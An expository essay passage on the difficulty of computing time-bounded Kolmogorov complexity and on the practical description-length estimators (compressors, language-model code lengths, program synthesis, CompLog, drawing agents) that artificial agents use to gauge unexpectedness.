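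The evidence that the minimum circuit size problem is NP-complete depends on assumptions or changes to the problem. Ilango's *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle* proves NP-completeness for a version in which the circuits can consult a shared random table. Hirahara and Ilango later proved an approximate version NP-hard under several strong assumptions. Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets proved a related problem NP-hard under only two assumptions, one about cryptography and one about the length of logical proofs. In nearly all earlier proofs of NP-hardness, solutions can be translated quickly in both directions between the two problems. Their proof lacks this property, and they show that, under their assumptions, any NP-hardness proof for their problem must lack it.

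### Typical strings and one-way functions

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, which an agent may never meet. Evidence that MINKT is hard in more ordinary cases comes from cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and if such functions exist, so do secure pseudorandom generators. Every long output of such a generator has a short, fast program that prints it, while a sequence of coin tosses almost never does. A fast method for MINKT could therefore distinguish the generator's outputs from coin tosses, which would make the generator insecure, so no such method can exist if one-way functions exist.

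Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved in 2020 that the connection also holds in the other direction. One-way functions exist exactly when every fast method gets Kᵗ(x) wrong for a noticeable, though possibly small, share of random strings, where the time limit t grows as a power of the string's length. A program that always answers "about as long as x" is within roughly 20 bits of the correct value for all but one in a million random strings. The hard parts are finding exact values and recognising the rare strings that have short programs, which are the strings that matter for surprise.

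Nobody knows in general whether problems that are easy on typical inputs must also be easy in the worst case. In *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) study this question for the polynomial hierarchy, a family of problems that includes NP. They connect it to two versions of the problem of approximating a relative of Kᵗ. Both versions require separating strings that have a short program running within time t from strings that don't. In the easier version, strings in the second group have no short program even with a far larger time limit, such as t². In the harder version, the second limit is only slightly larger than t. The paper proves that a fast method for the easier version always leads to one for the harder version if and only if a polynomial hierarchy that is easy on average must also be easy in the worst case.

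### When the order of description matters

Time limits also affect coincidences. Dessalles measures the strength of a simple coincidence by the number of bits that knowing the first situation saves in describing the second. Without a time limit, this number is the same in either order, up to a term that grows with the logarithm of the length. This property of Kolmogorov complexity is called symmetry of information.

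With a time limit, the order in which an observer reads things can make a large difference. Suppose one notebook contains two large prime numbers and another contains their product. An observer who reads the primes first can describe the product in a few bits, as "multiply them". An observer who reads the product first would have to factor it to get the primes. If factoring is as hard as cryptographers believe, that takes too long, so this observer needs extra bits as a hint. The second observer therefore sees a weaker coincidence, even though both have read the same two notebooks.

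*Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews known results on symmetry of information. In 2004, Ronneburger proved that symmetry fails for Levin complexity, without relying on any unproved assumption. For a version of Levin complexity where everyone sees the same random string, symmetry fails on average exactly when one-way functions exist.

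The paper then considers descriptions in the form of nondeterministic programs, which can make guesses. Such a program for x must print x for at least one sequence of guesses and either x or a failure message for every other sequence. Given the product of two primes, a nondeterministic program can guess the factors, multiply them to check, and print them in order of size. The program describes the primes in a few bits, although an ordinary computer would still have to search for the right guess. Nondeterministic Levin complexity is the smallest sum of program length and logarithm of running time for such programs.

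Goldberg, Hu and colleagues prove lower bounds for these descriptions without any unproved assumption. For some constant ε > 0, no ordinary algorithm can decide within 2^(εn) steps whether a string of length n has at most a given nondeterministic Levin complexity. This holds even for methods that only have to check a supplied proof of a "yes" or "no" answer. If the programs that describe strings can also make random choices, even crude approximation is hard. No family of circuits of size polynomial in n can separate strings with descriptions far shorter than any fixed power of n from strings that are almost incompressible. The paper describes these as some of the strongest unconditional results about the difficulty of measuring complexity.

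Hu, Lu and Oliveira (2026) show in *Hardness of Computing Nondeterministic Kolmogorov Complexity* that a fast randomised method for the nondeterministic version of MINKT exists exactly when one exists for all of NP, which answers Ko's question for that version. They also cite proofs that ordinary time-bounded complexity is NP-hard to compute when the program receives a second string as side information. These proofs cover some cases of the conditional complexities in Dessalles's coincidence formula.

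But no observer can decode a nondeterministic description just by running it, so these lower bounds don't apply directly to C(s). The corresponding questions for ordinary programs remain open. Proving that MINKT has no fast method would also prove that P, the class of problems with fast methods, differs from NP. Nobody has proved that computing Levin complexity takes more than polynomial time either, though this looks easier to prove because the known search takes exponential time and a proof wouldn't settle P versus NP.

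### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some earlier results on description length relied on an assumption that turned out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. It stated that every method needs at least 2 to the power cn steps, for some constant c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI published a faster algorithm, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Its exponent grows in proportion to

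n log log n / √(log n),

which eventually falls below cn for every such c.

Ilango had used the hypothesis to argue that two versions of the minimum circuit size problem are hard, one for partial tables and one for formulas, a restricted kind of circuit. Both arguments have lost their support. The problems may still be hard, and Hirahara's later proof of hardness for partial tables doesn't use the hypothesis. The results that assume only that one-way functions exist still hold, because a slightly smaller exponent is still very far from polynomial time.

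The new algorithm doesn't speed up the search for short programs. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating MINKT has the same problem. If the question is whether a 50-bit program can print x within a million steps, the usual translation needs variables for every step, so at least a million in total. The algorithm could then take about 2⁹⁶⁷⁰⁰⁰ steps, even if its hidden constant were 1, whereas trying every program of up to 50 bits takes about 2⁷¹. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow also predicts that the algorithm will never beat the methods that practical 3-SAT solvers already use.

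P versus NP is still open, and so is the status of MINKT. As of 7 October 2026, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) listed 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but none about MINKT or the minimum circuit size problem. AI has been solving problems in this field quickly, so both questions may be settled soon.

### Are restricted observers any better off?

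Dessalles answers the problem of uncomputability by saying that C(s), unlike K(x), covers only what an observer with limited memory and time can do. This makes C(s) computable, but the drawback depends on which of two definitions he means. C(s) could be the length of the shortest description that the observer's mind allows within those limits, or the length of the shortest one the observer has actually found.

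The first definition requires a search, which is easy for a very simple mind. A machine with eight operations has only 262,144 sequences of six operations, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. Dessalles's program for lottery draws, which has a memory of four items, works on about this scale. But the eight-operation machine has more than 10¹⁸ sequences of 20 operations, so trying them all is impractical.

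Restricting the language doesn't guarantee that the shortest description is easier to find. Suppose an observer can describe a category only by listing alternatives, such as "round and red, or small and striped". Hirahara notes that finding the smallest such description is NP-hard, even given a table showing whether each possible case belongs to the category. The restriction helped researchers prove this, and whether finding the smallest unrestricted circuit is also NP-hard is still an open question.

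The second definition avoids the search for the shortest description because it counts only descriptions the observer has found. Computing C(s) then takes no longer than imitating the observer for the time allowed, and C has no error by definition. Dessalles uses this definition when he describes C(s) as the best compression found within a given time. It also suits psychology better, since a pattern can't surprise someone who overlooks it. The compressors and neural networks that artificial agents use likewise provide only the lengths of descriptions they have found.

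However, the theory must then explain how people search for descriptions, including why nearly everyone notices six consecutive numbers but few people recognise 28561 as a power of 13. The length of the shortest description doesn't explain this alone. Dessalles also loses part of his defence against the charge that he chooses classes freely, which was that only the shortest available description counts. In the example of the harp maker's death, any of the values from −22 to +5 bits could now be correct, depending on whether the observer thinks of the woman's trade or her surname.

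A description that an observer finds is never shorter than the shortest one, so the counting limit on how many outcomes can seem unexpected still holds for a prefix code. This protects observers of a fair lottery from constant false alarms, however badly they search. Observers who also have to work out Cw lack this protection, and will be surprised all the time if they easily find short descriptions but rarely think of ordinary causes.

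## How artificial agents estimate description length, and with what results

Designers of artificial agents have several working substitutes for the shortest description, and each one misses different patterns.

### File compressors

The simplest substitute is a file compressor such as gzip, which replaces repeated passages with references to earlier copies and gives common symbols shorter code words. In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compare gzip with two other methods on a sequence of 74 numbers between 0 and 255, which takes 592 bits to write out. The sequence consists of 22 arbitrary numbers, then three runs that rise in steps of three, one and five respectively, and finally a repeat of seven of the opening numbers.

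| Method | Length (bits) | Estimated unexpectedness if chance chose every number (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | More than 592 | 0 |
| Language model with arithmetic coding | 416 | 176 |
| Short program | 320 | 272 |

Gzip can use only one of these patterns, the repeat, and this saves less than the 18 bytes gzip adds for its header and checksum. The language model needed 2 bits for the last number of the first run, but 11 bits for the next number, which broke the run. The program used 181 bits to list the arbitrary numbers, 92 for the runs and the repeat, and 47 to join the pieces. The sequence and the world model are the same in every row, so the differences in unexpectedness come entirely from the estimator.

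File compressors work better on long files, where they can also measure similarity. Let Z(x) be the compressed length of x, and Z(xy) the compressed length of x followed by y. The normalized compression distance is

NCD(x, y) = [Z(xy) − min(Z(x), Z(y))] / max(Z(x), Z(y)).

If two news reports compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately and 1,500 together, their distance is (1,500 − 1,000)/1,200, or 0.42. The distance is close to 1 for unrelated files and should be close to 0 for identical ones. The numerator is a practical version of conditional complexity because it estimates how many more bytes one file needs when the other is available. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) mentions that other researchers got good results using gzip to classify texts with this kind of comparison.

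The distance can be badly inaccurate when a file is longer than the compressor's memory. gzip looks back only 32 kilobytes, so when it compresses two copies of a 50-kilobyte random file end to end, it can't match the second copy to the first. The file's distance from itself then comes out at about 1, when it should be near 0.

### Tables of small machines

Researchers can estimate the complexity of very short strings by running every small machine of a given type and counting how often each string appears as output. As with Solomonoff's distribution, a string's estimated complexity is the negative logarithm of its share of the outputs. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) describes this approach, called the coding theorem method, and an extension to longer objects.

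Unlike gzip, the table distinguishes between strings of only a few bits. However, its values depend on the chosen kind of machine, and the invariance theorem does little to limit this dependence for strings this short. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's experiments on small programs partly avoided this problem by comparing three kinds of machine.

The extension, the block decomposition method, cuts a longer object into blocks, looks up each block in the table and adds the values. The value of a repeated block is added only once, plus the bits needed to encode how many times it occurs. This works well for a string that repeats the same block, but it misses patterns that run across blocks. For example, if the blocks count upwards in binary (0000, 0001, 0010 and so on), no two are the same, so the method adds the value of every block.

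### Code lengths from language models

With a language model, the code length of a text is the total surprisal of its tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes this length as an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity that is reproducible if everyone uses the same model, coder and way of splitting text into tokens.

Delétang and colleagues showed in 2023 that such codes also work on data unlike the text on which the models trained. They compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, greyscale image patches, recorded speech and random bytes. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original:

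| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Random bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 100.0 |
| Small Transformer trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 |
| Chinchilla 70B, including its weights | 14,008 | 14,048 | 14,021 | 14,101 |

Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, compressed images better than PNG (58.5%) and speech better than FLAC (30.3%), although those formats were designed for such data. The paper's abstract gives even lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. The small Transformer was trained only on Wikipedia and, like the observer who had the coin's bias backwards, predicted other kinds of data badly, so it more than doubled their size.

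The last row looks absurd because the model's weights take up 140 gigabytes and the data only one. Whether to count the weights depends on which complexity is being measured. Kolmogorov complexity has to include them, since a program that prints the data must contain everything it uses. Description complexity, C(s), doesn't, because a description can rely on whatever the observer already knows, just as a story can rely on its listener knowing English.

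The same distinction applies to famous strings. A language model that has memorised the opening digits of π will encode them in few bits without being able to calculate the next ones. This is a fault in an estimate of K(x), but quite realistic in an estimate of C(s), since people also find famous things easy to describe. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) uses code lengths to measure memorisation, by estimating how many bits a trained model saves on a text compared with a reference model. Its cleanest test uses random strings whose true distribution is known, so any saving must come from memory.

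An agent needs two different code lengths to measure unexpectedness. If it used the same language-model score for both Cw and C, the result would always be zero. It needs to estimate Cw separately, based on how the world produces things rather than how often people write about them.

### Prequential coding

Prequential coding estimates description length by adding up a model's prediction losses while it learns. The sender doesn't have to transmit the model's weights, because the receiver starts with the same untrained model and trains it on each piece of data after decoding it. The observer who encoded 10,000 coin tosses in 7,226 bits while estimating the coin's bias was using a prequential code.

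The estimated description length of the 16-bit string 0101010101010101 depends on the learner. One learner tracks only the share of 1s, starting as before with one imaginary 0 and one imaginary 1. Its losses add up to 17.7 bits, more than the length of the string. A second learner keeps separate counts for what follows a 0 and what follows a 1, each started the same way. It loses 1 bit on the first symbol, log₂ 9 bits on the eight 1s that follow a 0, and log₂ 8 bits on the seven 0s that follow a 1, for a total of 7.2 bits. Doubling the string to 32 bits adds only about 2 bits to the second learner's total, but about 16.5 to the first's.

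Delétang and colleagues explain that, for a neural network, the total description length is the sum of the losses plus the length of the training script. For large networks, this gives a much shorter code than counting the weights, but both sender and receiver have to do all the training, which required too much computation for the models they tested. The result also depends on the order of the data and the training method.

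An agent can't use the running losses alone as Schmidhuber's reward, because he requires the old and new models to encode the same data.

### Asking a model for a program

A language model can also write programs, which brings the estimate closer to the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. In the KoLMogorov Test, a model receives a sequence of bytes and tries to write the shortest program that prints it. Yoran and colleagues used audio, Wikipedia text, human DNA and artificial sequences generated with a small programming language. The natural sequences were 128 bytes long, and the artificial ones averaged 76. General-purpose models wrote Python programs, which had five seconds to run. The researchers also trained their own models, called SeqCoder, on a million programs in the small language.

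| Data | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | SeqCoder 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 54.2% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| DNA | 50.3% | 24.8% | 0.0% |
| Audio, 8-bit | 36.4% | 15.0% | 0.1% |
| Artificial sequences | 44.7% | 33.3% | 92.5% |

These figures are the shares of programs that printed the right sequence, and most of those programs used no pattern in the data. In a sample of correct programs for natural data, more than 95% contained a copy of the input, in one piece or several. Even after compression with gzip, GPT-4o's correct programs were between 33% and 94% longer than the gzipped data. Part of this excess arises because gzip compresses short Python programs poorly.

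SeqCoder's correct programs for artificial sequences took 56% as many bits as gzip's output, but its training had already given it the right language and the right kind of pattern. On natural data it almost always failed. The general-purpose models did worse on longer inputs. On one kind of audio, Llama's accuracy fell from 47% for 16 bytes to 14% for 128 bytes, while gzip's compression improved.

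There seem to be no published scores for current models, which are far better programmers than those of 2024. The old scores are weak evidence of what a model could do now, and even weaker evidence of how complex the data is, because a model may fail either by missing a pattern or because there was none to find. Many 128-byte pieces of audio probably have no program much shorter than a good compressor's output, so a perfect programmer might score only a little better than a file compressor on them.

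An agent can apply the same method to other agents. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) uses a language model to write many Python programs that reproduce another agent's observed actions, and prefers the short ones when predicting that agent's next action. A program for a commuter who always turns left at the bakery needs only a line or two. The agent uses description length to choose between these programs, so an error in the estimate matters only if it changes their ranking.

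### Systems with tools

An agent with a calculator or a search engine needs shorter descriptions than a language model on its own. In *Agentic System as Compressor*, Qin and Zhang (2026) measure a tool's value by the average number of bits it saves. The sender and receiver share the model, the tools and the task, so the description length includes only the remaining information.

The system uses arithmetic coding when the receiver must recover the exact text. When many answers would be acceptable, the sender can use seed coding instead. A random seed is a number that fixes all of a model's random choices. The sender tries seeds until one makes the model produce an acceptable answer, then transmits that seed, which takes 5 bits if there are 32 to choose from. If every seed fails, the system uses arithmetic coding. The sender adds one bit to indicate which method it used.

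| Task | What the system gains | Bits without it | Bits with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text with each line reversed | A tool that reverses lines | 2.88 per byte | 0.74 per byte |
| Chess games | A list of legal moves | 9.83 per move | 6.55 per move |
| Hidden parts of proteins | A similar protein as a template | 200.7 per protein | 116.8 per protein |
| Proteins of a given family | Feedback on missing features | 403.0 per protein | 27.6 per protein |
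| Answers to questions | Relevant documents | 24.5 per answer | 6.2 per answer |

The question-answering result is the most useful for a theory of relevance. Relevant documents shortened the answer's description in all 100 cases. Irrelevant ones saved 3 bits on average but lengthened the description in 24 cases, presumably by pointing the model towards something false. Scoring a document by the number of bits it saves is close to Dessalles's second-order relevance.

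A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so specifying one at random takes about 5 bits. The small language model needed 6.55 bits even with the list of legal moves, so it seems to have predicted the moves worse than random guessing from the list would. The list helped mainly because the model was so poor at chess.

The largest saving from feedback, 375 bits per protein, depends heavily on the length of the fallback code used for failures. Feedback raised the success rate from 68% to 98%. A success takes about 6 bits to encode, so the published averages imply that each failure took more than 1,000. If the fallback code were half as long, feedback would save about half as many bits, although it would help just as much in finding acceptable proteins.

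Seed coding can also measure the description length of a story's meaning. The sender writes a summary and looks for a seed that makes the model turn it back into a story that a second language model judges to have the same characters, conflict, events and ending. Encoding 64 short stories word for word took an average of 445.5 bits each. Encoding their meaning took 292.1 bits with one attempt at the summary and 127.5 with 64 attempts. Stricter judging made the codes longer. The number of bits therefore depends on how long the agent searches and what it counts as the same story, as C(s) should for a limited observer. Qin and Zhang used small models and samples, and they warn against applying their figures to systems in everyday use.

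### Retrieval costs and CompLog

Dessalles's ranking of presidents used another substitute for description length, the effort of retrieving something from memory. This estimate takes little computation, but it covers only items on the list, and combining items requires extra rules.

*From Probabilistic Programming to Complexity-based Programming* (Sileno and Dessalles, 2023) supplies such rules in a framework called CompLog. In probabilistic programming, the user attaches probabilities to facts and rules, and the system calculates the probability of whatever the user asks about. CompLog uses bits instead, with one count for thinking of something and another for its happening in the world. In one example, an eagle takes 4 bits to think of and 12 to meet, so meeting one is unexpected by 8 bits. A pigeon takes 4 bits to think of and only 3 to meet, which gives −1. Since "bird" takes 3 bits,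 the system would call the pigeon a bird and the eagle an eagle.

CompLog finds each complexity by searching a network for the path that takes the fewest bits. Suppose x, y and z each take 4 bits to get from scratch. Either x or y takes 1 bit to get from z, or 3 bits to get from the other. An observer can think of z and get both x and y from it, which takes 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 bits. In the world, producing x or y from z uses z up, so the shortest route is to produce x and get y from it, which takes 4 + 3 = 7 bits. The pair's unexpectedness is the difference, 1 bit.

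Sileno and Dessalles suggest that CompLog may be faster than a probabilistic system because it doesn't track whole distributions, but they haven't tested this. The idea is plausible for a single goal, since finding a minimum-weight path is easy. When several goals can share steps, as x and y share z, the search becomes a version of the Steiner tree problem, which is NP-hard.

Keeping only the path with the shortest description also makes negation awkward. A fair four-sided die has a 3/4 chance of not landing on 1, which corresponds to 0.4 bits. CompLog removes the 1 and finds the remaining face with the shortest description, which takes 2 bits. It has to repeat the search and combine the results to account for all three remaining faces, whereas a probabilistic system just subtracts 1/4 from 1.

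Étienne Houzé, Dessalles and colleagues have used the number of bits needed to retrieve an event to find memorable events in smart-home records, which contain more events than most owners would want to read. They treat an event as memorable if simple filters can retrieve it. Suppose a home has logged 4,096 events, so that identifying one by its position takes 12 bits. If "the hottest day" takes only 5 bits, that day's record stands out because its description is 7 bits shorter. An ordinary opening of the fridge has no comparably short description. The method suits a system that summarises a month of events for its owner, but it might miss a slow leak that produces only unremarkable readings. To report such a leak, the system would need some measure of harm.

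### Agents that draw

The Poietic Generator is a shared picture in which each player controls one part and nobody sets a goal. Olivier Auber created it in 1986, and researchers have since used it to see what agents do when they try to maximize unexpectedness.

Saillenfest, Dessalles and Auber (2016), in *Role of Simplicity in Creative Behaviour*, used a grid of 5 by 5 pixels, with a simple program in charge of each one. The pixels could be black or white. Changing a pixel cost about 5.6 bits, 4.6 to say which pixel and 1 for the colour. The researchers wrote the description code by hand: a plain grid took 1 bit, a diagonal 4, a triangle 5 and a straight line 7. Each agent scored a possible target picture by

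Cw(reference → target) − C(target) − Cw(now → target),

where the reference is the last simple picture the group completed. The first two terms are the target's unexpectedness, and the third is the work still to be done.

When the grid has just turned white, a black diagonal scores −4, because the two generation terms cancel. If one pixel on the diagonal turns black by chance, the remaining work falls by 5.6 bits, the score rises to 1.6 and the agents start to complete the diagonal. A line with one black pixel still scores −1.4, so a second pixel must turn black by chance before the agents start to complete it. When the group completes a picture, that picture becomes the new reference and is no longer unexpected. The agents then change colour at random until another target looks worthwhile.

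The group moved unpredictably between simple patterns and visited nearly all of them. From a plain grid it went to a diagonal 44% of the time and to a line 24% of the time, although there are ten possible lines and only two diagonals. The group kept moving because, under the measure, a finished picture loses its unexpectedness. Its preference for diagonals comes from the estimator instead, and would probably reverse if the code gave lines 4 bits and diagonals 7. Saillenfest and colleagues call the study a proof of principle and accept that people wouldn't regard the results as truly creative. They add that their short list of patterns wouldn't work on larger grids, where human players draw horses and houses.

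Language models can recognise horses and houses, so Auber's later experiments used them as players. In *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, each agent controlled a square of 20 by 20 pixels and received a description of the whole canvas at every step. The sessions had between nine and 25 agents and lasted about an hour. Auber added constraints in four phases:

| Phase | Rule | What happened |
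|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Elaborate individual drawings with no common pattern |
| 2 | Describe the canvas within a word limit or copy a neighbour | Shapes became simpler and spread |
| 3 | Maximize the unexpectedness of the whole canvas | Agents completed each other's shapes |
| 4 | Also predict how the canvas will change, with a public ranking of the best predictors | Temporary leaders and followers appeared |

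In the third phase, a separate agent watched the canvas and told the drawing agents how unexpected it was. They responded by preserving promising structures, simplifying chaotic areas and complicating dull ones. They also completed half-recognisable shapes, once turning an oval beside a cat-like figure into "a cat drinking milk". Drawing that scene requires many pixels in particular places, but describing it takes only four words, so it should score well on unexpectedness.

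At other times the agents reduced an area to a plain circle or line, the confusion of plainness with short description mentioned earlier. A detailed cat can have a shorter description than an irregular blob, since "cat" covers most of it. The formula doesn't favour plain pictures, so the error is in the estimator. Counting bits might prevent it. Using a version of seed coding, an agent could add the length of a caption to the number of bits needed to recover an acceptable picture from it, and the total would probably be lower for the detailed cat than for the blob.

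The fourth phase is harder to interpret. Agents could see which of them predicted best, and they copied those leaders. This made the leaders' choices more influential and the canvas easier for the leaders to predict. When a new motif took over, the leaders changed. Auber asks whether the public ranking created this hierarchy, and answers that some agents already attracted more imitation in the second phase, before there was a ranking. However, he didn't control for an agent's position on the canvas or its place in the prompt, either of which could produce the same effect.

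Auber describes all these results as preliminary and "suggestive rather than conclusive". The drawing agents and the agents that judged them were copies of one language model, so they may have agreed because they shared habits. The agents also remembered only the previous step. The most important gap for the theory of unexpectedness is the lack of a comparison group. No phase gave the agents equally detailed feedback about some other quantity, such as how recognisable the canvas was, so the cat and its milk may have resulted more from the feedback than from the formula.
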